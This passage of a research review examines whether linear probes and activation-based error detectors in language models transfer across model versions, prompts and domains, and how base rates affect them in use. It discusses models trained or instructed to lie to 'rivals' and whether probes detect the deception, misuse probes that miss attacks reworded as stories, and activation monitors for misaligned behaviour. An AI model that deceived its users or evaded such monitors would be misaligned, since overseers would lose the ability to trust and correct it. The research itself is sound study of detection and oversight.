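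The neuron scores are a less likely explanation, although they share the name CETT. In *ReLU² Wins* (2024), where the name originated, CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and measures the effect of leaving out a whole group of weakly contributing neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi expand it as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits" and multiply a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector, without dividing by the size of the MLP output. Their scores can therefore change with the scale of the activations. In Vankadaru and colleagues' study, raw activations and normalised scores almost always gave AUROCs within 0.003 of each other. That comparison used training and test cases from the same data, so normalisation might still matter for transfer.

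The intervention results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different outcomes. The neurons can affect whether a model goes along with a prompt without much affecting whether its answers are right. For Gemma 3 4B, Nguyen's control puts the effect on compliance with false information at level 2 on the scale of causal evidence. None of the three main studies shows that switching the neurons off reduces factual errors.

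This limits what the causal result implies about transfer. A signal for excessive compliance should help detect errors a model makes by answering when it should decline. It may be of little use for classifying a program as safe or faulty, where the model has to choose one of the two labels. The good results on invented things in five of the six models fit this prediction, but the failure in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't. Vaddi and Vaddi's failed transfers aren't strong evidence against the third view either, because they found that their neurons had no effect on hallucination, so by their own measurements they were testing correlational signals.

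Later papers have nevertheless treated the compliance result as evidence about errors. Vaddi and Vaddi write in their review of earlier work that scaling the neurons "modulates hallucination rates", though they later note that the outcome was compliance. Chen and colleagues, in the citation study, credit Gao and colleagues with showing that suppression reduces errors in factual question answering. But when Cavus and colleagues switched the neurons off, accuracy on TriviaQA fell, the opposite of what that description would lead a reader to expect.

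## New model versions and changed prompts

A detector can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model changes. Developers usually release a base model, trained only to predict text, and then versions that have had further training, called post-training, to follow instructions, for example. It would be useful to keep the same probe from one version to the next, because refitting it takes new labelled examples.

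When a model is updated, an error detector's labels can change along with the activations, because the new version may answer correctly where the old one erred. Some other probes, such as those for harmful requests, don't have this difficulty, since whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model that receives it.

A new prompt leaves the model's weights alone, but it can change what a probe detects just as much.

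### Frozen probes on successor models

The most direct test of frozen probes concerns harmful requests rather than truth. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

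The training prompts came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt it hadn't been trained on. The table gives AUROCs and shows, as an angle, how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned.

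| Base model | Probe on base model | Distilled: frozen / refitted | Angle | Instruction-tuned: frozen / refitted | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

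The change in the frozen probes' AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, and refitting them would have added at most 0.033. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound toxic, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Tsatsos left out successors made by reinforcement learning alone because their activations were almost identical to the base model's, so they couldn't be used to test whether a probe still works after the model changes.

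The probes' ranking of prompts was more stable than their alarm rate. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models, but 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones. AUROC doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on how the prompts are ranked.

Part of the stability may come from the wording of the prompts. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the text had an AUROC of 0.640, not far below the weakest base-model probe's 0.669. The wording stays the same when the model changes, so a correlational signal that relies partly on wording can keep working on a new model version for this reason alone.

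### Why a rotated direction can still work

A turn of 35 degrees sounds large, but AUROC isn't very sensitive to it. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and let d be the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

If the two groups have the same spread, equal in every direction, and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the distance d between them along a frozen probe is cos θ times the distance along a refitted one. In the distilled Llama model, the refitted probe's AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to a d of 2.09. The direction turned by 35.1 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.818, so the frozen probe should have a d of 1.71 and an AUROC of 0.886. Its measured AUROC was 0.897.

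A frozen probe may also do as well on the new model as on the old one. In an invented two-dimensional example, unsafe prompts in the base model average 3 higher than safe ones in the first dimension and the same in the second. In the successor, they average 3 higher in the first and 2 higher in the second, so the direction has turned from (3, 0) to (3, 2), or about 34 degrees. If the frozen probe uses only the first dimension, where the difference is still 3, its AUROC stays the same as long as the spread there does. A refitted probe can also use the second dimension and do better. This fits the table above, where the refitted probe beat the frozen one on all eight successors.

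On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the refitted probes' d, more than the 82 to 86 per cent expected from the angles alone. Some of the rotation may therefore have been in dimensions that hardly affect the probe's score. Ying and colleagues weight their cosine by the variation in the data for the same reason. Tsatsos treats the difference as exploratory, because it rests on four models and didn't appear consistently in the instruction-tuned ones.

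The rotation was also mostly unrelated to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by about the same angle. An auditor who measured only the angle would learn that the model had changed, but not whether the probe still worked.

### Moving a probe between unrelated models

A successor shares its base model's architecture and starts from its weights, so the coordinates of the two roughly correspond. Models from different developers have no such correspondence and often have different numbers of dimensions. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, therefore fitted a rotation between each pair of models before moving a probe. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and looked for the matrix R that minimises

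Σ |R aᵢ − bᵢ|²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the centred activations for sentence i in the old and new models. R may rotate the activations but not stretch them. A probe with weights w in the old model then has weights Rw in the new one, without any labelled examples from there.

Across six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, moving probes from one model to another worked well when the label was a property of the text. A difference-of-averages probe for telling true TruthfulQA answers from false ones reached an AUROC of 0.82 after the move, compared with 0.87 for one trained in the receiving model. On a mathematics collection, moved probes kept about 95 per cent of the above-chance AUROC, although their cosine similarity with the receiving model's own probes was only about 0.13.

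Results were worse when the label depended on the model's behaviour. Alpman and Altun tried to predict whether a model would change its answer to suit the user. When they applied probes trained on one model to another, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression and from 0.78 to 0.71 for the difference-of-averages probe. Models change their answers on different questions, so even if a probe's direction transfers perfectly, the probe can still predict the original model's behaviour instead of the new one's. Over all 300 prompts, they attribute 31 per cent of the difference-of-averages probe's loss to these label differences and the rest to the direction. On a narrower set of prompts common to both models, they attribute 98 per cent to the labels.

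The probe that was best in its own model wasn't the best one to move. Alpman and Altun compared a family of directions much like Sadeghi and Becker's, from probes that correct fully for the variation within each group to the plain difference of averages. These are the AUROCs on TruthfulQA:

| Correction for variation within groups | Within a model | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly full | 0.853 | 0.602 |
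| Slight | 0.931 | 0.813 |
| None (difference of averages) | 0.873 | 0.824 |

Alpman and Altun give a statistical explanation for this result. A probe that corrects for variation puts weight on dimensions where the activations vary little. Estimates of those weights are noisy, and those dimensions match poorly between models. When they fitted such probes on two halves of the same data, the two directions had little in common, but the differences of averages from the two halves were nearly the same. On this explanation, the result doesn't support the third view, even though the difference of averages was also the stronger direction for steering truthfulness in Marks and Tegmark's and Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

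More flexible maps reproduced the new model's activations more closely than a rotation did, even with 20,000 sentences, but probes moved with them did worse. These maps shrink dimensions in which ordinary text varies little, and the truth probes rely partly on those dimensions.

Alpman and Altun restricted their work to reading activations after preliminary attempts to write rotated activations or weights back into a model failed criteria they had set in advance. Their experiments therefore don't show whether signals that influence a model's output transfer more easily than signals that don't.

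### Error detectors across training checkpoints

Only one of these experiments tested how well a model's own errors could be predicted across successive versions. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, used checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Their probes process a question before the model answers it and predict the model's chance of success, measured as the share of correct answers in eight samples. The questions came from six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Each checkpoint had its own labels, so questions that became easier for the model changed category.

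They compared a small transformer that reads activations from every layer with a LoRA probe, which makes small adjustments to the model's own weights. These are the AUROCs in OLMo 3 7B for probes trained at step 200,000 and then frozen:

| Checkpoint tested | Small transformer | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|
| Step 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.674 |
| Step 800,000 | 0.763 | 0.613 |
| Step 1,400,000 | 0.741 | 0.583 |
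| Last | 0.751 | 0.568 |

The small transformer lost almost nothing, and one trained much later, at step 1,400,000, did only slightly better on the last checkpoint (0.778). In another model, Apertus 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.743 over a similar span. According to Liu and colleagues, the LoRA probe deteriorated because its adjustments no longer suited the changed weights. A linear probe had little accuracy to lose, since it reached only 0.581 even on the checkpoint it was trained on.

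Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and success is an "invariant property" of the architecture. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned which questions are hard. A question that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the next, so a difficulty score would keep its AUROC even if the next checkpoint computed its answers differently. Comparing the probe with their two baselines, the model's loss and the linear probe, would not reveal this.

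Another experiment fits the simpler explanation. When Liu and colleagues added noise to a checkpoint's weights, the model's actual success rate fell from 50 to 29 per cent, but the rate predicted by a frozen probe fell only from 52 to 46 per cent. The probe still ranked the questions about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.76, even though it now overestimated the success rate.

### How post-training changes what transfers

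A refitted probe doesn't necessarily generalize the way the original did, because post-training can change how the signals for different tasks relate to one another. Ying and colleagues compared probes fitted separately to the base and chat versions of Llama models. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. In the chat versions, the AUROCs were 0.59 and 0.62, respectively. Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

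Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they didn't test this by intervening on the separation. Even the 0.74 is too low for a dependable detector. Their result doesn't conflict with Tsatsos's, since Tsatsos kept the task and the probe fixed and changed the model, while Ying and colleagues changed the task within each version.

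*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements about the locations of cities and tested them on negated ones, fitting a new probe for each version of two models. The AUROCs below are converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores, which correspond to the d used above. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, teaches a model to imitate example conversations.

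| Negated statements | OLMo 2 7B: base / fine-tuned | Apertus 1.5 8B: base / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on simple statements | 0.18 / 0.69 | 0.16 / 0.98 |
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Model's own answers | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.27 / 1.00 |

Both base models contained the information needed to judge every negated statement, but their answers reflected it poorly. Fine-tuning corrected the answers and made the probe for simple statements rank true negated statements above false ones.

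Laubrock steered both models along the direction separating true from false negated statements. In the fine-tuned versions, this moved the answers towards the correct one more than steering along random and other control directions did. In the base versions it had no reliable effect, although a probe could tell true from false perfectly there too. A direction with no detectable influence in one version may therefore have some in the next. Likewise, causal validation in an old version doesn't establish that a direction has the same influence in a new one.

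The truth signal became more influential and more general at the same stage of training, as the third view would predict. But the evidence is thin. The steering direction came from negated statements and the transferred probe from simple ones, so no single direction passed both tests. Laubrock also describes the steering as a consistency check. In the base models, even a direction chosen to match the model's answers gave mixed results against the controls.

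How well a probe transfers also depends on which token it reads. In another task, six models judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Probes moved between base and post-trained versions lost at most 0.15 of d on average at any depth when they read the text's own tokens. They lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers when they read the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. A loss of 0.15 would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to about 0.90, a loss of 0.7 would lower it to about 0.82, and a loss of 1.9 to about 0.52.

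Many of the probes on the text tokens had reached the maximum measurable score, which could hide small losses. But the results were much the same on the short chat messages, where the probes scored below the maximum. Laubrock compared the two positions only for authorship, not for truth. If the difference between positions holds more widely, Tsatsos's results are a poor guide to error detectors. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the request, whereas many error detectors read them at or just before the answer, where post-training seems to alter them more.

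None of these five studies compared a causally validated signal with a correlational one across model versions. Tsatsos reports no interventions, and neither do Liu and colleagues. Ying and colleagues steered within a single model, and Laubrock steered within each version but did not use the result to choose a detector. Gao and colleagues found that their hallucination neurons, which affect compliance, also predicted errors in base versions of their models, but they did not compare these neurons with a non-causal signal.

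Whether the third view should apply to new versions depends on how much of the old mechanism survives, and Tsatsos cites evidence on both sides. Prakash and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model kept track of entities with the same components as its base model, while Nguyen and colleagues found that the mechanism behind refusals depended on the post-training method. A direct test would take a causal subspace and an ordinary probe from the same base model, keep both fixed, score them on the new version's errors, and repeat the intervention in the new version.

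### Labels that coincide on honest answers

At least one study has directly compared the two kinds of signal on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues altered the prompts within a task and found that probes on causal variables lost less accuracy than probes on the last token. Those changes didn't affect what the model was supposed to answer. A prompt that asks for a false answer does, and it can also change what a probe's score means.

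*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, explains why. In its game, a model should tell an ally the secret bit and a rival the opposite. The table shows all four cases:

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the two ally rows, the bit and the prescribed answer are the same. If a researcher trains one probe to read the bit and another to read the prescribed answer, using only conversations with allies, both probes get identical labels and end up with identical weights. Calling the result a "truth probe" reflects the researcher's intention, since the data fit the name "answer probe" equally well. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing.

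With a rival the two labels are opposites, so for any probe trained only on allies,

AUROC for the bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

An AUROC of 0.006 for the bit in Gemma-2-9B is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe that reads the prescribed answer would produce this score, so the score alone doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, and its training labels distinguished the bit from the prescribed answer.

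The argument can't be used to predict which reading a given probe will follow. Probes trained on conversations with allies scored 0.815 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.969 in Mistral-7B on conversations with rivals. Both models had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. In another Llama-3.1-8B, trained with different settings until it lied to every rival, the score was 0.056.

Jayabahu also ruled out some simpler explanations. The model answered with one of two letters, and the prompt reassigned the letters to 0 and 1 each time, so a probe couldn't succeed by reading which letter the model was about to output. The successful probe also wasn't the failed one with its sign reversed. The cosine between them would then be −1, but it was between 0.53 and 0.59 in the final layers of four models.

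Bürger and colleagues' account of negation has the same structure, with affirmative statements in place of allies and negated ones in place of rivals. The remedy is again to include cases in which the candidate labels disagree. For a model that might be deceiving people, however, this requires labelled examples of its deception, which may not be available until some has been detected.

### Frozen and refitted probes on reworded prompts

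Aliasing can make refitting a probe for a new condition worse than keeping the old probe, even though the refitted weights suit the new activations. Without changing the model's weights, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions for dealing with rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a strict order always to lie. Jayabahu fitted a probe under one reference instruction, then scored the other 14 with both that frozen probe and probes refitted for each instruction. All the probes were trained on allies only.

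On conversations with rivals, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of the truth. The frozen probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same conversations. Both were 100 per cent accurate on new conversations with allies, so the usual test on held-out data couldn't have shown which to trust.

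The model's behaviour didn't explain the spread in probe scores either. Two instructions led it to lie to rivals 80.3 and 80.5 per cent of the time, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

On the queue problem described earlier, the frozen probe fell below chance and the refitted one was perfect, so freezing isn't always better. A frozen probe shows whether an existing detector still works, while a refitted one shows what a new detector would learn from the available labels. If those labels are ambiguous, a difference between refitted probes may come from the fitting rather than the model.

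### Steering with the better truth detector

Jayabahu then steered with both directions, one trained on allies only and the other on allies and rivals together. This comes close to comparing causal influence and accuracy under a changed prompt, and the results go against the third view.

Small pushes along the jointly trained direction, up to about 9 per cent of the typical length of the activations, had almost no effect on either the Gemma-2-9B trained to lie to rivals or one that had only been told to lie. The pushes might have been too weak, so Jayabahu increased them sixteenfold. In the trained model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful even when the pushes were 1.35 times as long as the activations.

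In the instructed model, larger pushes did change the answers, but the direction trained only on allies changed them more. For cases where the bit was 1, the table gives the share of truthful answers to rivals under a positive push minus the share under an equal negative push. The push size is relative to the typical length of the activations.

| Model and layer | Push size | Trained on allies and rivals | Trained on allies only |
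|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed, layer 24 | 0.46 | +0.427 | +0.984 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed, layer 32 | 0.34 | +0.125 | +0.452 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to lie, layer 32 | 0.27 | 0.000 | +0.036 |
| Gemma-2-9B, queue problem, layer 32 | 0.35 | −0.004 | +0.037 |

In the Qwen model, a push of about 1.1 times the typical length along the ally-only direction made every answer truthful when the bit was 1. A push of the same size along the jointly trained direction still had no effect, but one twice as large made 57 per cent of these answers truthful. Pushes this large move the activations far outside their normal range, so they are weak evidence about how the model works on its own.

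The direction that detected truth better was thus less effective at changing the answer. The ally-only direction may mainly represent the answer the model is about to give. If so, pushing along it should change the answer, but reading it should not reveal the truth once the model starts to lie. Choosing a lie detector by its influence on the output could then favour the wrong direction.

The experiment doesn't establish that the ally-only direction controls truthfulness, because the pushes may only have favoured one value of the bit. In the instructed Gemma model at layer 24, large pushes along either direction completely determined the answer, so the model was truthful only when the bit matched that answer. Ablation was also inconclusive, because a new probe could still recover the bit after Jayabahu removed the jointly trained direction.

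The accuracy comparison is also not a fair test of transfer, because conversations with rivals were new to the ally-only probe but were part of the jointly trained probe's training data. Comparing how well the two directions generalize would require testing both probes on a condition that neither was trained on. Jayabahu used the queue problem as a new condition, but tested only the jointly trained probe on it.

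## Relying on internal detectors in use

Anyone who uses an error detector has to choose the score above which it flags an answer, and then decide whether to block flagged answers, mark them as doubtful or check them another way. AUROC doesn't help much with either decision, because it doesn't show how often a flag will be correct.

### Base rates and false alarms

The value of a flag depends on the share of answers that are wrong (e), the share of wrong answers that the detector catches (c), and the share of right answers that it flags by mistake (f).

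share of flags that are correct = e × c / (e × c + (1 − e) × f)

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 2 per cent are wrong. The detector catches 80 per cent of the errors and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the right answers. After a distribution shift, it catches 40 per cent of the errors and raises false alarms on 20 per cent of the right answers.

| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are correct |
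|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 160 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 25% |
| After the shift | 80 of 200 | 1,960 of 9,800 | 4% |

If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, these detectors have AUROCs of about 0.96 and 0.66. The first raises three false alarms for every error it catches, even though its AUROC would look excellent in a paper. The second raises more than 24, although an AUROC of 0.66 on a new task might be taken as partial transfer.

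The same detector looks much better where errors are common. If 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, 87 per cent of the first detector's flags would be correct. Test collections often contain far more errors than a good model makes in use, so test results can overstate how well a detector will work.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports such a difference for responses that six models wrote from supplied documents. About 35 per cent of all the responses contained unsupported claims, and the best probe had an F1 score of 0.76 at the default threshold. Only about 10 per cent of the responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo contained such claims, and F1 fell to 0.40 for these two models. The probe also ranked their responses less well, but someone who saw only its AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 would have little reason to expect so large a fall in F1.

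### Cheaper baselines

A probe is worth its cost only if it adds something to output confidence. On TriviaQA, Roy and colleagues found output confidence ahead in five of seven models:

| Model | Parameters | AUROC of probe | AUROC of output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
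| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The comparison even gives the probes an advantage, because Roy and colleagues report each probe's best result from five token positions. But the experiment used a single set of 500 questions and mostly old, small models.

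One advantage of probes is that they can flag a question before the model produces any text. A system could then search for documents or pass the question to a stronger model without first generating an answer. Just before the first token, the AUROC was 0.663 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 in Qwen2.5-7B. In these two models, the signal was significantly stronger at that point than four tokens later, though only the result for Pythia-1.4B remained significant after correction for multiple tests. An AUROC of 0.63 is too low for blocking answers but might be enough to decide which questions should get extra computation.

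Detecting errors before the model answers seems to work best when few answers are possible. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that, for short and tightly constrained answers, a probe using only the question performed almost as well as methods that also use the answer. On tasks with long contexts and several reasoning steps, the methods that used the answer were clearly better.

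Other researchers report large advantages for probes over sampling methods, which ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) studies models with weights stored at reduced precision. The best probe beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367 AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the sampling methods never scored above 0.633, so they were weak baselines.

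Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a similar gap in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.533 for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Lee and colleagues used ready-made right and wrong answers, whereas Roy and colleagues used answers that the models had written. A model may assign a correct answer a low probability just because it would have worded it differently, so its confidence is a weaker guide to whether text it didn't write is correct. Roy and colleagues' comparison is therefore more relevant to checking a model's own answers.

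### Simple probes and complex ones

Lee and colleagues also compared their linear probe, trained with a penalty on large weights, with twelve more elaborate designs that used features such as changes between layers or the model's vocabulary. Eleven of these could be scored on the dataset they were trained on, and their average AUROCs ranged from 0.680 to 0.890, all below the linear probe's 0.952. The twelfth could not be scored this way because it only aligns one dataset with another. A small neural network on the same activations differed from the linear probe by at most 0.002. Averaging linear probes from five layers gave 0.954, and its main benefit was removing the need to know the best layer in advance.

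The signal was also simple. When Lee and colleagues removed the direction between the average activations of right and wrong answers, the AUROC fell to 0.499. Using that direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, and most of the remaining gain came from accounting for how activations vary within each group.

None of this made the probe work on the model's own answers. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe scored 0.943 on ready-made answers to TruthfulQA questions. When Lee and colleagues applied the direction between the averages to answers the model had written, it scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. A buyer who saw only the score on ready-made answers would have had no reason to expect this failure.

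### Answers based on documents

Many companies give a model documents to answer from, and want to know whether the response says anything the documents don't support. Rathmayr and colleagues check this by giving the documents, the question and the finished response to a second model, the observer, and applying a linear probe to the observer's activations. Because the probe doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote the response, it can check models whose weights are private.

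They trained the probe on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth. With four different observers, it reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on new responses from the same collection. They then applied it to HaluEval without further training:

| Task | RAGTruth (same collection) | HaluEval (new collection) |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summarisation | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
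| Dialogue | not included | 0.682–0.804 |

RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the weaker result on dialogue. But it does contain summaries, and transfer was worst on those. So a detector trained on one version of a task may not work on another.

Pooling responses across tasks, which Dubanowska and colleagues criticised, also raises the overall RAGTruth scores. The best probe's AUROC is 0.894 with pooling, but 0.859 when the results of the three tasks are averaged instead. Still, this probe did much better within each task than the one Dubanowska and colleagues tested.

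Asking the observer directly whether the response contained unsupported claims gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, far worse than probing it. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

### Names and dates in long answers

A long response can mix accurate and invented details, so a single score for the whole response is of limited use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score each token as the model generates it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, and scored each entity by its highest-scoring token.

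In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several responses and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. The probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics, although they were trained on labels about entities. Probes trained on long responses worked well on short answers, but those trained on short answers did poorly on long responses. Most of the transfer experiments in earlier sections used short answers or single statements, so their results may not extend to the long responses that people often ask for.

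The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for evidence about each entity. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84 per cent of the labels. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues inserted errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 80.6 per cent of these errors but also marked 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. Labels have the same base-rate problem as detectors. If one entity in ten were wrong and these rates held, only about 36 per cent of those labelled as hallucinated would actually be wrong. A probe trained and tested on such labels could partly be learning the labeller's mistakes.

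False alarms also add up over a long response. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a response containing 40 correct names and dates would have two false flags on average. Obeso and colleagues showed that a system can stop and decline to answer when a score gets too high, but they think more work is needed before practical deployment.

### Probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), is the most detailed account of probes in a commercial product. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not factual errors, but the engineering problems are similar. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and training on prompts that long takes a lot of compute, so Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that would work on long prompts after training only on short ones.

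| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

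The linear probe fails because averaging dilutes the signal. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up 0.01 per cent of a million-token prompt, so it barely moves the average. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt. Training it on long prompts solved the problem, but at 22 times the cost. The sliding-window version averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a high score. One probe of this type flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

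These results qualify Lee and colleagues' conclusion about simple probes. More complex probes did no better than simple ones when the training and test data matched, but a well-chosen design was decisive when the input length changed.

When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would affect many users. They also combined the probe with a language model, which judged only the cases where the probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low. When about 8 per cent of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

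A second check can also help with rare errors. In the example with 10,000 answers, suppose a slower checker examines the 650 flagged before the shift. If it independently catches 80 per cent of errors and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of right answers, about 152 flags remain and 84 per cent of them are correct. However, the two checks together catch only 64 per cent of all errors. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since two detectors often make the same mistakes.

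Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues don't present the probes as a complete defence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the sliding-window probe missed 42 per cent of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is similarly cautious. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more, and monitors that read activations are more urgently needed. Anthropic already runs some activation monitors in production, based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. These monitors look for misaligned behaviour, so their performance isn't direct evidence about detecting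 factual errors.

### Local recalibration and joint training

There are two main ways to prepare a detector for several domains: recalibrating it for each one with labelled examples from that domain, or training a single detector on as many domains as possible.

The simplest recalibration changes only the threshold. If the detector ranks answers poorly, it needs new weights, and results from Lee and colleagues suggest that a small sample may not be enough to train them. When they adapted Mistral-7B probes from one dataset to another with 500 labelled examples, the average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on the new dataset. An AUROC of 0.703 would rarely be good enough for use, although Lee and colleagues describe the result as rapid recovery.

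Even measuring the catch rate is hard when a model errs 2 per cent of the time. A random sample of 500 answers would contain only about ten errors. If the detector caught eight of them, the 95 per cent interval for its true catch rate would run from about 49 to 94 per cent. Evaluators can find errors more easily by labelling a larger share of the answers that the detector scores highly, but they must then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

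The training examples must also resemble the intended use. Rathmayr and colleagues trained one probe on 15,090 document-based examples and another on at least six times as many ordinary question-and-answer pairs, which had no documents and were labeled automatically. The probe trained on the smaller set had AUROCs 0.08 to 0.21 higher, even after they removed the largest of the other differences between the two probes.

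It isn't clear how finely one needs to divide the domains. Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, and the directions for the halves had a cosine of 0.85, compared with an average of 0.12 between datasets. They take this as evidence that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination. But the two halves share a format and a source, so the directions could equally well depend on formatting. If they do, changing the template could matter more than changing the subject.

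Joint training produces one detector to maintain. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their probes generalized broadly only with both varied training data and a suitable design. However, Azizian and colleagues' joint probes failed in domains absent from training.

The two policies are best combined. Joint training is a sensible starting point when varied labelled data exist, but the user still needs local examples to set the threshold and check whether the detector works in their setting. When local labels are plentiful, it is safer to fit the detector's weights to them too.

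### What intervention evidence adds

Evidence from interventions can't replace the local test. Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B along their hallucination direction while it answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Compared with ten random directions, strengthening this direction made the model less truthful and removing it made the model more truthful. That is stronger causal evidence than most error signals have. Yet in the instruction-tuned version of the model, the corresponding direction was useless for detecting errors in answers the model wrote itself.

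Repeating the intervention on answers the model writes could show whether the model uses the signal in those answers too. But by then the user would probably have enough labelled answers to test the detector directly.

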